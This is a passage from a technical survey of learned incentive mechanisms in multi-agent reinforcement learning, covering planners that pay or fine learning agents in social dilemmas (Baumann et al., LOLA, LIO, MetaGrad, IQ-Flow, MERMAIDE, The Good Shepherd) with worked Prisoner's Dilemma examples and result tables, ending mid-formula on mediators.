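Baumann and colleagues instead have the planner maximise welfare as it will be after each player's next update:

*V*(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ *V*(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ᵀ∇₁*V* + Δθ₂ᵀ∇₂*V*.

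The approximation holds when the updates are small. The next step is to differentiate the right-hand side with respect to θ*ₚ*. The first term drops out because *V* doesn't depend on θ*ₚ*, and for the same reason ∇₁*V* and ∇₂*V* behave as constants. Only the updates remain. As before, each player's update is

Δθ*ᵢ* = η*ᵢ*(∇*ᵢVᵢ* + ∇*ᵢVᵢᵖ*),

and the original payoff *Vᵢ* doesn't depend on θ*ₚ* either. Only the planner's payment *Vᵢᵖ* does, which leaves

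planner's gradient = Σ*ᵢ* η*ᵢ* (∇*ₚ*∇*ᵢVᵢᵖ*)ᵀ ∇*ᵢV*.

The last factor, ∇*ᵢV*, measures how welfare would change if player *i* changed its policy. The middle factor measures how changing the planner's parameters would redirect that player's learning. Their product is positive when changing the payments would push the player in a direction that raises welfare. The planner takes a step of size η*ₚ* along this gradient each time the players take a step.

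### One step in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the planner has a single parameter, a bonus *b* for cooperating, and both players cooperate with probability *p* = 0.25. In the 2018 study, each player's policy is also a single number θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). A small change in θ changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.1875 times as much.

Each unit of *p* costs a player 1 in the original game and earns it *b* from the planner. It also raises welfare by 2, because the other player gains 3. The planner's gradient therefore has these ingredients for each player:

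| Quantity | Per unit of *p* | Per unit of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the player's own payoff, without the bonus | −1 | −0.1875 |
| Extra push towards cooperation from raising *b* by 1 | +1 | +0.1875 |
| Change in welfare | +2 | +0.375 |

The product of the last two entries in the right-hand column is 0.0703 per player, or 0.1406 for both, before multiplying by the step sizes. This is positive, so the planner raises the bonus. But the players are still learning to defect and will continue to do so until *b* passes 1.

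The planner therefore has to win a race. Its gradient contains the square of *p*(1 − *p*), so it fades as the players approach certain defection. If all the steps are small, the two learning rules together give

*p* = 1/4 − *b*(2 − *b*)/(8η*ₚ*).

With η*ₚ* = 1, cooperation falls to 12.5% by the time the bonus reaches 1, and then recovers. With η*ₚ* below 1/2, the players almost stop cooperating before the bonus reaches 1, and learning stalls.

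The study lists a step size of 0.01 for both the planner and the players. With those values, the bonus in this simplified version would stall at about 0.01. The study's planner was a small network, so the comparison isn't exact, but the planner's success suggests that the code scales the gradient up somewhere. Leaving out the factor η*ᵢ* would scale it up enough.

### Results in three games

Baumann and colleagues ran each game for 4,000 episodes of one round each and repeated every experiment ten times. Both players began by cooperating a quarter of the time. The planner could give or take at most 3 per player per round, and a small term in its objective penalised large payments. The planner calculated expected payoffs from exact formulas, so it didn't have to estimate them from play.

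The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs used throughout. The payoffs for Stag Hunt and Chicken differ slightly from those in the earlier tables. In both games, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0 in Stag Hunt, while in Chicken the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 2.

The table gives the average probability that both players cooperate, with welfare in brackets. The maximum welfare is 6 in all three games.

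| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% (2.024) | 0.004% (2.00) | 3.7% (5.44) |
| With the planner | 98.7% (5.975) | 99.1% (5.964) | 99.0% (5.995) |
| 4,000 more episodes with the planner off | 0.48% (2.60) | 99.6% (5.986) | 53.8% (5.728) |

The planner produced nearly complete cooperation in all three games. It almost tripled welfare in two of them but raised it by only about 10% in Chicken. Without the planner, one Chicken player usually yielded to the other, which already gives a welfare of 5.5.

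With the planner off, the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt match the equilibria of the original games. The result in Chicken is less clear. With these payoffs, a player does better by defecting when its partner cooperates more than two-thirds of the time, so mutual cooperation is unstable. The only stable end points have one player cooperating and the other defecting. Yet both still cooperated 53.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points across runs. Some runs had probably not settled after 4,000 episodes, because the temptation to defect is only 0.5, half that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a learner that is nearly certain to cooperate changes slowly.

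### From rewards to fines

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation. Once the players were cooperating, it stopped paying them and punished defection instead.

A bonus of 1 for cooperating and a fine of 1 for defecting have the same effect on a policy-gradient learner, which responds to the difference in payoff between its actions. They differ in how often the planner has to use them:

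| Probability of cooperating | Average bonus per player | Average fine per player |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The planner's objective subtracts 0.0002 times the size of the expected payments, and it counts fines as a cost just like rewards. Bonuses are therefore cheaper while cooperation is rare, and fines are cheaper once it is common. (As printed, the formula adds up a player's expected rewards and fines before measuring their size, so the two can cancel. At 25% cooperation, a bonus of 3 combined with a fine of 1 would count as free.)

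As defection became rare, the planner's payments fell towards zero. A mediator that can offer rewards but not impose fines would have to pay 2 in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Threatening fines costs almost nothing while everyone cooperates, but cooperation collapsed after the planner was switched off, which shows that it has to remain ready to impose them.

### When the planner can only redistribute

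Baumann and colleagues also tested two harder versions of the planner's task. In the first, its payments to the two players had to add up to zero, so it could only move money between them. In the second, it had to estimate its gradient from play. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, with the average payments per round in brackets.

| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
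|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, exact values | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.1% (0.45) | 99.0% (0.41) |
| Redistribution only, exact values | 91.4% (0.61) | 69.2% (0.19) | 98.9% (0.31) |
| Unrestricted, estimated values | 61.3% (3.31) | 96.0% (4.89) | 52.2% (2.65) |

A redistributing planner that treats both players alike can't reward mutual cooperation or penalize mutual defection. It can only make a lone defector compensate its partner. This is enough in Chicken because, as the researchers point out, the players already want to avoid mutual defection. The planner only has to discourage lone defection, which takes a transfer of just over 0.5.

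In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a transfer of *t* changes the reward for cooperating by as much as a bonus of *t*, so any amount above 1 is enough to favour cooperation. But the cap on payments restricts transfers more, because an unrestricted planner can combine a bonus of 3 with a fine of 3, for a total incentive of 6 to cooperate, while a transfer can provide at most 3. The weaker incentive slows learning, which may account for the drop to 91.4%.

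Performance fell most in Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in this game makes mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, and transfers can do neither. This can't be the whole explanation, because a transfer above 1 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did. The planner may have trouble finding that transfer. Welfare in this Stag Hunt is 2 + 4*pq*, where *p* and *q* are the players' chances of cooperating. One player's cooperation therefore adds 4*q* to welfare. This gain is 1 at the start and falls to zero as the partner learns to defect, so a planner that is slow to raise the transfer loses the gradient it needs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's cooperation always adds 2 to welfare.

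The spread of results fits this account. The standard deviation in Stag Hunt was 45.3 percentage points, which is what seven runs near 98.9% and three near zero would produce. In each run, the planner seems to have either succeeded or failed almost completely.

### When the planner has to estimate its gradient

The planner's rule multiplies the effect of its payments on a player's learning by the effect of that learning on welfare. Without exact formulas, the planner has to estimate both effects from the actions and rewards it observes. At the start, both players cooperate in only one round out of 16, so a small sample contains little information about the outcome the planner is designed to promote.

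With estimated values, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the planner paid more than four times as much. Cooperation held up best in Stag Hunt, at 96.0%. Baumann and colleagues suggest the incentives don't have to be precise there because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The planner still spent 4.89 a round in that game, close to the maximum of 6 for two players, so it seems to have kept paying for cooperation that no longer needed support.

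Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) reimplemented the method in *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a course project at ETH Zürich. Using estimated values, they reached 100% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They attribute the improvement to averaging over batches of 1,024 samples instead of one. This is plausible, but they also changed the players' learning algorithm, the planner's network and the step size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

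Their planner kept raising its payments to the cap of 3, even with a penalty for large payments. When the penalty was too strong, the planner paid nothing and the players defected.

Ji and colleagues trace this to the first-order approximation. In the one-bonus example, the planner's gradient, leaving out the step sizes, is 4*p*²(1 − *p*)², which doesn't depend on the bonus *b*. Raising the bonus from 2 to 3 therefore appears just as useful as raising it from 0 to 1 for the same policies, although any bonus above 1 is already enough to reverse the players' learning. If the penalty also grows in proportion to the payment, the planner does best with either the smallest or the largest payment allowed. However, the original planner's payments fell over time, so the behaviour may depend on how strong the penalty is and what it measures.

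### Shaping another player for one's own benefit

The planner's rule is an adaptation of LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. LOLA has no third party. One of the players looks ahead, and maximises its own payoff after its opponent's next learning step. For player 1, this adds a term to the ordinary gradient:

η(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

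The structure is the same as the planner's. One factor measures what player 1 gains when player 2 changes its policy, and the other measures how player 1 can redirect player 2's learning. But player 1's payoff *V*₁ replaces social welfare, and player 1 has to influence player 2 through its behaviour because it can't make payments.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes anticipating an opponent's next learning step, which means responding to where the opponent will be, from shaping that step. Anticipation alone would be useless to the planner, because if it treated the players' next updates as fixed, its payments would have no effect on welfare. Its whole gradient therefore comes from shaping.

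In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA's extra term is zero. Player 2 loses 1 per unit of cooperation whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cannot change what player 2 learns. Two LOLA players would defect, but a planner could change the payoffs.

LOLA needs the iterated game, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player who returns cooperation makes cooperating profitable for its partner. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA players learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), while pairs of ordinary gradient learners mostly defected. The LOLA players cooperated out of self-interest, and no planner had to stay in place to pay or fine them.

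This result depends on the game. A player who shapes its opponent for its own gain has no reason to protect the opponent's payoff, and Baumann and colleagues note that LOLA doesn't always promote cooperation. A planner that maximises welfare counts both payoffs equally, though it may accept an unequal division if the total is higher.

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner that doesn't look ahead, which is false when two LOLA players meet. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push players away from stable points where ordinary learning would have left them.

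Earlier researchers had blamed this second problem on the false assumption. To test this, Willi and colleagues trained networks to produce updates that correctly take each other into account. Their method converged for a wider range of look-ahead step sizes than LOLA. But they proved that even mutually consistent updates can fail to preserve stable points, so correcting the assumption doesn't remove the problem.

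The planner assumes that players follow the gradient of their own immediate reward, and the players in the 2018 experiments were designed to do so. Players that anticipate the planner's response would violate this assumption and could learn to exploit the payments.

### Larger games

The main experiments use only two players with one parameter each, and the planner sees every action and knows the players' parameters and gradients. Baumann and colleagues leave testing the planner with parameters estimated from behaviour to future work. Foerster and colleagues tested such estimates for LOLA, and its players still learned to cooperate in a dilemma played on a grid.

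Baumann and colleagues also tried a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players, who learned to cooperate when the planner was present and to defect when it was absent. They conclude that the approach scales easily to more players, but this game is an easy test. Each player still loses 1 by cooperating, and the benefit of 3 is spread over the other nine, so the planner faces the same incentives as with two players and needs the same bonus of just over 1.

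Games with many moves are much harder. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) applied the rule to the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can, they average zero. They cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

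The planner again had full information, including the players' value functions. In each of five runs of 250,000 episodes, welfare rose above zero, but by very different amounts, and no run reached full cooperation. The gains were sometimes split unequally between the players, and in one run a player ended up well below zero. Baumann suspects that the planner may have rewarded or punished players for taking coins of any colour, which would leave one of them collecting more than the other. He describes the training as brittle and says it took more than 100,000 episodes.

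Ji and colleagues found no improvement in cooperation in two other grid games, Wolfpack and Gathering. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. Each earns 5 if both are near the prey when it is caught, and a wolf that catches it alone earns 1. In Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily remove a rival with a beam. The players were larger networks with memory, trained for 14 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

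Training failed with the original rule, which updated each player using only its total payment for an episode, with no indication of which moves had earned it. Ji and colleagues then attached a separate adjustment to every move. The wolves learned to hunt, but they cooperated no more than wolves trained without a planner. The planner did improve performance for weaker networks without memory, which had failed to learn a workable policy with PPO alone. The extra signal apparently helped those players learn the basic task, but this is not evidence that it taught them to cooperate.

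## Simulations of planners that look further ahead

Baumann and colleagues' planner predicted the players' next learning step with a first-order approximation and became unreliable in games with many moves. To address this, some later researchers let the players learn from the payments and then measured their behavior. Others estimated long-run consequences, either by training the players many times or by working out what each action would eventually earn. Several of these methods handle games with states, where a move can change what the players face later, though so far only in small simulations.

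### Players that pay one another

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, a method without a planner. Each player has a second network, an incentive function, that rewards the other players according to what they do.

One test is a game called Escape Room. A player earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other players pull a lever, and each player who pulls it loses 1. Ordinary learners never earn a positive reward. With two players, one could give the other slightly more than 1 to pull the lever and then collect 10.

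LIO trains each player's incentive function on what happens after the other players have learned from the rewards it gives them. The players play an episode, update their policies on all the rewards they received, and play a second episode. Each incentive function is then updated to increase its owner's game reward in the second episode minus the rewards it gave out in the first. Adding a "give reward" action and training it with ordinary reinforcement learning works badly, because reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards from the same episode, while the recipient changes its behaviour only in later episodes, after it has learned.

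LIO subtracts this cost from the incentive function's objective, not the policy's, because the policy doesn't choose the payments. If the policy bore the cost, a player in Escape Room would earn less whenever its partner pulled the lever. It could then learn to avoid situations where it has to pay, including the ones that lead to the door. The drawback is that each policy counts the payments the player receives but not the ones it makes, so it maximises a total higher than the player's actual earnings.

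Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO players with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is plausible with the payoffs used here, because a partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a player, who can induce it with an incentive of just over 1. If both players do this, the transfers roughly cancel. In the experiments, LIO players also reached the best outcome in Escape Room. However, the method helps only if the players' owners choose to install it.

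### Measuring welfare after the players have learned

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, gave the incentive function to a central planner and left the players as ordinary learners. Their method, MetaGrad, repeats four steps:

1. The players play under the current incentives. This produces a first set of trajectories, which are records of states, actions and rewards.
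2. Each player updates its policy on that set, with the incentives counted as reward.
3. The players play again with their new policies, which produces a second set.
4. The planner adjusts the incentives using both sets.

In the last step, the planner follows

Σ*ᵢ* (∇*ₚ*θ̂*ᵢ*)ᵀ ∇*ᵢV̂* − ∇*ₚ*cost,

where θ̂*ᵢ* stands for player *i*'s policy parameters after its update, *V̂* is social welfare under the new policies, and ∇*ₚ* is the gradient with respect to the planner's parameters. The product has the same two factors as the first-order planner's gradient. The planner estimates the incentives' effect on learning from the first set, and the effect of that learning on welfare from the second set. The second set then serves as the first set of the next round, so the method needs no extra play.

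This partly fixes a flaw in the first-order planner, whose gradient in the Prisoner's Dilemma was the same for every size of bonus. Suppose both players cooperate 25% of the time and take one large learning step (η = 10). A bonus of 2 raises cooperation to 68%, and a bonus of 5 raises it to 99.8%. Measured after that step, a further small increase in the bonus is worth about 130 times less at 5 than at 2, so the planner has little reason to keep raising it. With a step size of 0.01, the new policies hardly differ from the old ones, and the advantage disappears.

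The formula allows any number of player updates before the planner moves, but Yang and colleagues used one in every experiment. They write that the players would ideally converge under each set of incentives before the planner judged it, but that this takes too much play. They also doubt that waiting for convergence is always worthwhile, because the planner only needs good incentives at the end of training, and the players' best response to a provisional set may not indicate how best to change it.

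The planner has access to the players' parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could instead learn to imitate the players from their behaviour and differentiate through those imitations, as earlier methods did.

#### Escape Room and Cleanup

The main baseline is a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning alongside the players. In Escape Room, both planners could raise a player's reward by up to 2, and the researchers ran each method eight times.

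With five players, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible welfare is 3 × 10 − 2 = 28. The planner has to pay each lever-puller just over 1, which leaves about 26. With ten players and five lever-pullers, welfare after these payments is about 40. MetaGrad reached both of these post-payment figures. In a two-player version, it learned to pay slightly more than 1 to the player at the lever and nothing to the one at the door.

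The ordinary planner failed in seven of its eight runs. The eighth used the same random seed as the search for training settings, so it may have succeeded because of the tuning. This planner had the same difficulty as a "give reward" action, in that a payment below 1 also produces no visible change in the outcome.

Yang and colleagues also tried Baumann and colleagues' method on the two-player game. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became numerically unstable, so they stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

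Cleanup is a larger test, played here by two players on a seven-by-seven grid. Each apple is worth 1 to the player who collects it, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and a player who clears the waste leaves the apples to the other. Over ten runs, MetaGrad rewarded one player for cleaning while the other harvested, and welfare came close to that of a single policy controlling both players. With the ordinary planner, both players competed for apples and welfare stayed low.

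#### A simulated tax economy

The largest test was a simulated economy in which players with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and each player receives an equal share of the revenue. Welfare is productivity multiplied by an index of equality. The researchers ran each method four times.

MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than the ordinary planner or a fixed schedule based on US federal tax rates. Compared with the US schedule, it led to more production but less equality, and even the lower-skilled players had higher incomes, because trade increased. The ordinary planner was the researchers' own reimplementation of the AI Economist, an earlier system that beat the US schedule in its original tests but didn't here. The ordinary planner still did better here than in Escape Room. Players in this economy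 earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always has some signal to learn from.

In a second version of the test, the players first learned to work without taxes. MetaGrad again beat the ordinary planner, but in one of its four runs, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes.

Another run shows the danger of planning for the short term. By episode 1,300 the planner had learned to tax skilled players heavily, which made incomes almost equal and raised welfare at once. The skilled players then learned that high earnings weren't worth the effort, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner changed its policy, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000. In a simulation such a slump only uses computing time, but in a real economy people would have had to live through it.

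### Removing the dilemma instead of steering the learners

MetaGrad requires knowledge of how the players learn. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes that requirement by changing the game so that the self-interested action is also the cooperative one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means making cooperation the dominant action. Any competent learner should then cooperate, whatever its algorithm.

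The IQ-Flow planner stores records of play and trains networks to estimate three long-run values for each action open to a player, given what the others are doing:

- what the action earns for the whole group
- what it earns for that player in the original game
- what it earns for that player with incentives included

The players may behave poorly, so the planner uses implicit Q-learning, a method that can estimate the value of good behaviour from records of worse behaviour. The planner uses the first estimate to find the cooperative action and the third to find the action a self-interested player would choose under the current incentives. If the two actions differ, the planner changes the incentives to align them.

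The planner finds the direction of change by simulating an update of its third estimate on one batch of records and checking the result on another. The gradient therefore passes through the planner's own learning, not the players'. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperating partner, the self-interested values are 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. IQ-Flow applies a softmax to these values, which gives cooperation a probability of 27% and a loss of −ln 0.27, or about 1.3. A bonus for cooperating lowers the loss. Once the bonus passes 1, cooperation has the higher value and IQ-Flow sets the loss to zero.

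This rule prevents the escalating payments that Ji and colleagues saw, but it can leave the bonus only just above the threshold. For a policy-gradient learner, a bonus of 1.01 gives only a hundredth of the incentive to cooperate that a bonus of 2 gives. In practice, errors in the estimates and large training steps may push the bonus well past the threshold.

Two optional penalty terms discourage wasteful incentives. One applies where the self-interested action was already cooperative in the original game, and the other restrains large incentives early in training, when they may reward the wrong action.

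The method also picks the cooperative action by looking at one player at a time, which can miss gains that require both players to change. In the Stag Hunt that Guresti and colleagues use, a player facing a defector raises the group's total from 2 to 3 by cooperating, so cooperation is clearly the target. In the version that Baumann and colleagues used, the total is 2 either way, so a single-round estimate would give no reason to cooperate with a defector, although both players would gain if they switched together.

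#### Results and a failed replication

Guresti and colleagues first tried the method on repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with the payoffs in the opening tables and incentives of at most 2. By the end of training, cooperation had the higher value in all three games, both in a single round and over the long run. These runs had no baselines and served only to illustrate the method.

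They then compared IQ-Flow with MetaGrad. In the five-player Escape Room, both reached a total of 28, but IQ-Flow got there sooner. In the ten-player game, IQ-Flow reached 45, while their implementation of MetaGrad did no better than having no planner at all. They say they couldn't reproduce the published result. Without the cost of the incentives, the earlier optima of 26 and 40 become 28 and 45, so IQ-Flow's higher totals don't mean better outcomes. The main text doesn't give the number of runs.

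In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched the welfare of players who share all their rewards, and MetaGrad came close. Unlike IQ-Flow, MetaGrad also gave incentives to the harvester, who didn't need them. Dropping the cost terms made IQ-Flow perform worse.

IQ-Flow's results became erratic late in training, which the researchers attribute to the players' policies drifting too far from the planner's. So they restarted the players from scratch every 1,000 episodes and took measurements every 500, so that the dips after each restart wouldn't count. The restarts make the comparison less direct, because players outside a simulation can't usually be restarted.

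Guresti and colleagues also ran a final test that is more useful to anyone who wants to deploy such a planner. They froze a trained planner and paired it with new players, who learned much faster and ended with higher welfare than players who shared all their rewards.

### Steering an unfamiliar learner at a cost

A planner may also have little time to experiment on a learner it has never seen before. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with one planner, called the principal, and one player. The principal wants the player to choose a particular action but sees only what the player does, and each intervention reduces the principal's reward.

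The player faces a bandit problem with ten actions, whose unknown average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and has 200 steps to find a good one. At each step the principal picks a level of 0, 0.5 or 1, adds that amount to the reward of its preferred action and subtracts it from all the others. A level of 0.5 raises the preferred action's reward by 1 relative to the others, which is always enough to make it the best action for that step, so the principal's main difficulty is deciding when to spend the money.

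MERMAIDE combines a world model with an intervention policy. The world model is a network with memory that predicts the player's next action from its past actions and the principal's interventions, and the policy uses this prediction. Banerjee and colleagues train the policy by meta-learning. For each training player, they let the policy adapt over practice episodes and measure how well the adapted version does. They then change the starting weights so that adaptation works better across all the players. The policy should then need only one practice episode to adapt to a new player.

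In a preliminary experiment, the player chooses between cooperating, which pays *u*, and defecting, which pays 1 − *u*. An intervention adds 1 to the payoff for cooperating and subtracts 1 from the payoff for defecting. If the player responds to average payoffs, the principal has to intervene in a fraction (1 − 2*u*)/2 of the rounds to make cooperation as attractive as defection, or one round in five when *u* = 0.3. After one practice episode, the meta-learned principal intervened at about the right rate with new players, while a principal trained by ordinary policy gradients did not adapt. Training was much slower when the principal observed *u* with noise.

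In the bandit experiments, the researchers trained the principal on 15 players and tested it on 10 others, with three random seeds. Some players used UCB, a rule that favours actions the player has rarely tried and so explores mostly at the start. Others used ε-greedy, which picks a random action a fixed share of the time. The principal's score is the number of times the player chose the preferred action, minus the weighted cost of intervening. The table gives this score after one practice episode.

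| Trained on → tested on | No intervention | Neither part | Meta-learning only | World model only | MERMAIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, low exploration → same | 3 | 119 | 133 | 123 | 154 |
| UCB, low exploration → high | 12 | 77 | 77 | 75 | 87 |
| ε-greedy, 10% random → same | 3 | 115 | 122 | 115 | 138 |
| ε-greedy, 10% random → 50% | 11 | 22 | 12 | 38 | 37 |

The combination was best in nearly every comparison, but its advantage disappeared in the last row. Some of the drop in that row is unavoidable, since a player that chooses at random half the time will take any given action in at most about 110 of 200 steps on average. When Banerjee and colleagues trained principals on such players, those without a world model stopped intervening. These principals scored 2 to 4 when tested on players that acted randomly 10% of the time, while the principal with only a world model scored 102.

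MERMAIDE did worse when the new player used a different algorithm from the players in training. A principal trained on UCB players and tested without practice on ε-greedy players scored 103 when 10% of the player's choices were random, while the world model alone scored 91. At 30% the principal scored 30 and the world model alone scored 68, and at 40% they scored 8 and 28. A principal that did nothing would have scored 9. Meta-learning prepares a principal for players like those it has trained on, and can lower its score with players that are much less predictable.

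In the experiments with a UCB player, 20 interventions in the first 20 steps worked better than 20 spread evenly over the episode, because the early ones reached the player while it was still exploring. An ε-greedy player never stops exploring, so the principal has to keep intervening.

These tests involve one player at a time and a problem without states. The player doesn't anticipate the principal's response, and the researchers leave adversarially adaptive players for future work.

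### Training the players afresh each time

The most direct way to judge a planner's rule is to hold it fixed, let the players learn under it for a long time, and observe the result. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, new players with random starting policies take many learning steps against a fixed "mechanism". In the outer loop, the mechanism is updated to increase its total return over the whole learning period, including the early part before the players have settled.

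They tested it on twelve repeated games with two players and two actions, in which each player's move can depend on the previous round. The mechanism is one of the two players and maximises its own payoff, so the results are more about shaping an opponent than about welfare. Training took 10,000 outer updates, each following 50 learning steps by the opponent. They averaged results over five random seeds.

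The first version of the algorithm differentiates through all 50 steps. The second treats the opponent as a black box. It tries 256 slightly altered mechanisms, trains an opponent against each, and moves towards the ones that did well. In eleven of the twelve games, both versions matched the best alternative, which might be a simple fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. They clearly won only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the first version also beat LOLA, which looks one step ahead.

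A second experiment is closer to a real mediator. Four players contribute to a common pool that grows by 60%, and the mechanism decides how to divide it. Here it maximises the players' welfare, and over 50 seeds it did better than four standard rules for dividing the pool. (The researchers also tried it with human participants.)

#### When long training is worth the cost

The one-bonus Prisoner's Dilemma shows what a longer look-ahead adds. Suppose both players again start by cooperating 25% of the time and learn with a step size of 1. Their starting welfare is 3. The table compares a bonus just below the threshold of 1 with one just above it.

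| Player updates before the planner measures welfare | Welfare with a bonus of 0.9 | Welfare with a bonus of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Until convergence | 2 | 6 |

After one update, the difference is so small that noise could easily hide it, but after 50 updates it is obvious. Full convergence gives the most accurate comparison but can leave the planner without a gradient. Bonuses of 0 and 0.5 both end in a welfare of 2, so a planner that starts at zero and makes small changes would see no benefit. Stopping somewhat short of convergence preserves the gradient.

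Long training therefore works better when the players' first reaction is misleading, as in the tax run where equality rose before production fell. It also suits a rule that will stay in force for years, because the long-run response then matters most. But the planner must be able to restart the players easily, which usually requires a good simulator. If the players take a lot of computation to train, or can't be restarted, a gradient through one or a few updates is the practical choice.

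A planner can also combine the two, as the first version of *The Good Shepherd* does, but it has to store every intermediate policy to differentiate through them. Balaguer and colleagues don't test how the results change with the number of inner steps, so the experiments don't show what the best balance is.

The methods differ most in what they need to know and how much training they require:

| Method | What it must know about the players | How far ahead it looks | Main cost |
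|---|---|---|---|
| First-order planner (2018) | Parameters and gradients | One predicted update | Very little |
| MetaGrad (2022) | Parameters and gradients | One actual update in the experiments | Differentiating each player's update; no extra play |
| IQ-Flow (2023) | What they see, do and earn | Long-run value of each action, but not how players learn | Training several value networks on stored play |
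| MERMAIDE (2023) | Past actions, plus similar players to train on | A 200-step episode of learning | Many training episodes, then one for each new player |
| Nested loops with gradients (2022) | The full learning process and the game | 50 updates | 500,000 player updates |
| Nested loops with black-box search (2022) | Nothing beyond the mechanism's own returns | 50 updates | 128 million player updates |

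The last two figures are for one training run on one of the matrix games, where an exact formula gives each payoff. For large networks in a game like Cleanup, the search version would need far more computation.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The results so far date from 2018 to 2023 and used small networks or simpler learners as players. Several more recent designs avoid differentiating through the players' updates.

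*ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner and its players in alternating gradient steps, with each agent treating the others' current policies as fixed. In this respect its planner resembles the ordinary one that failed in Escape Room. It was tested on a tax simulator with households, firms and banks, where taxes affect welfare directly and the planner gets an immediate signal. Welfare rose well above that of a free market, the only baseline in that test. *ADAGE* focuses on approximate solutions and offers no convergence guarantee.

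*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) has the planner adjust its incentives more slowly than the players learn. At each step the planner observes the players' current behaviour, computes the gradient of its social objective at that point, and moves the incentives along it. The planner doesn't need to know the players' learning rule, which can be a best-response or projected-gradient method, among others. But the players must approach an equilibrium whenever the incentives stay fixed, which rules out learners whose behaviour keeps cycling.

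Two other designs start with a mathematical model of the players and learn its unknown parts. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner chooses payments that both reveal the players' costs and move the players towards the desired behaviour. The design assumes that players always give their best response, so there is no learning process for the planner to anticipate. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers games whose state changes linearly and whose costs are quadratic. The planner sets incentives for a whole "season" of play, then uses a noisy record of that season to set incentives for the next.

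Each of these four planners is either a reinforcement-learning policy or an explicit update rule, not a language model. The 2026 designs need more structure than MetaGrad or IQ-Flow, which learned from images of the Cleanup grid without a formula for the players' costs.

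## Simulations of mediators that players may refuse

Planners change what players earn, whether or not the players agree. Ivanov and colleagues object to a common form of this, in which researchers get players to cooperate by giving them a share of one another's rewards. Suppose an engineer makes a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma maximise social welfare instead of its own payoff. The player will always cooperate, because cooperating adds 2 to welfare whatever its partner does. It earns 3 with a partner of the same kind, but 0 against a selfish player, who earns 4.

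Ivanov and colleagues call this *unconditional* cooperation, where the only goal is high welfare. *Conditional* cooperation also requires that no player can gain by deviating, so the outcome is an equilibrium among players who still pursue their own interests. Tit-for-tat in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is an example.

The objection is weaker if a planner actually pays the players, because a player who cooperates for a large enough bonus still serves its own interests. In an updated version of the paper, Ivanov and colleagues accept that a changed reward can be seen as an outside payment. The problem is then to find how little the planner can pay, and they write that none of the reward-changing methods they list addresses it. That is slightly too strong, since the list includes Baumann and colleagues' planner, which has a penalty for large payments. Ivanov and colleagues avoid payments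 altogether by using a mediator that acts only for the players who delegate to it.

### How the mediator learns

The players who delegate form a coalition, and the mediator has a separate policy for every possible coalition. A single network represents all these policies. It takes as input what a player observes, who is in the coalition and which member it is acting for, and it outputs that member's action probabilities. Delegation lasts for *k* moves, which Ivanov and colleagues call the commitment window. With *k* = 1, players decide before every move whether to delegate.

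The players and the mediator all use actor-critic training. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the total reward still to come, known as the value *V*. After each move, the critic's error for player *i* is

δ*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* + γ*Vᵢ*(next state) − *Vᵢ*(current state),

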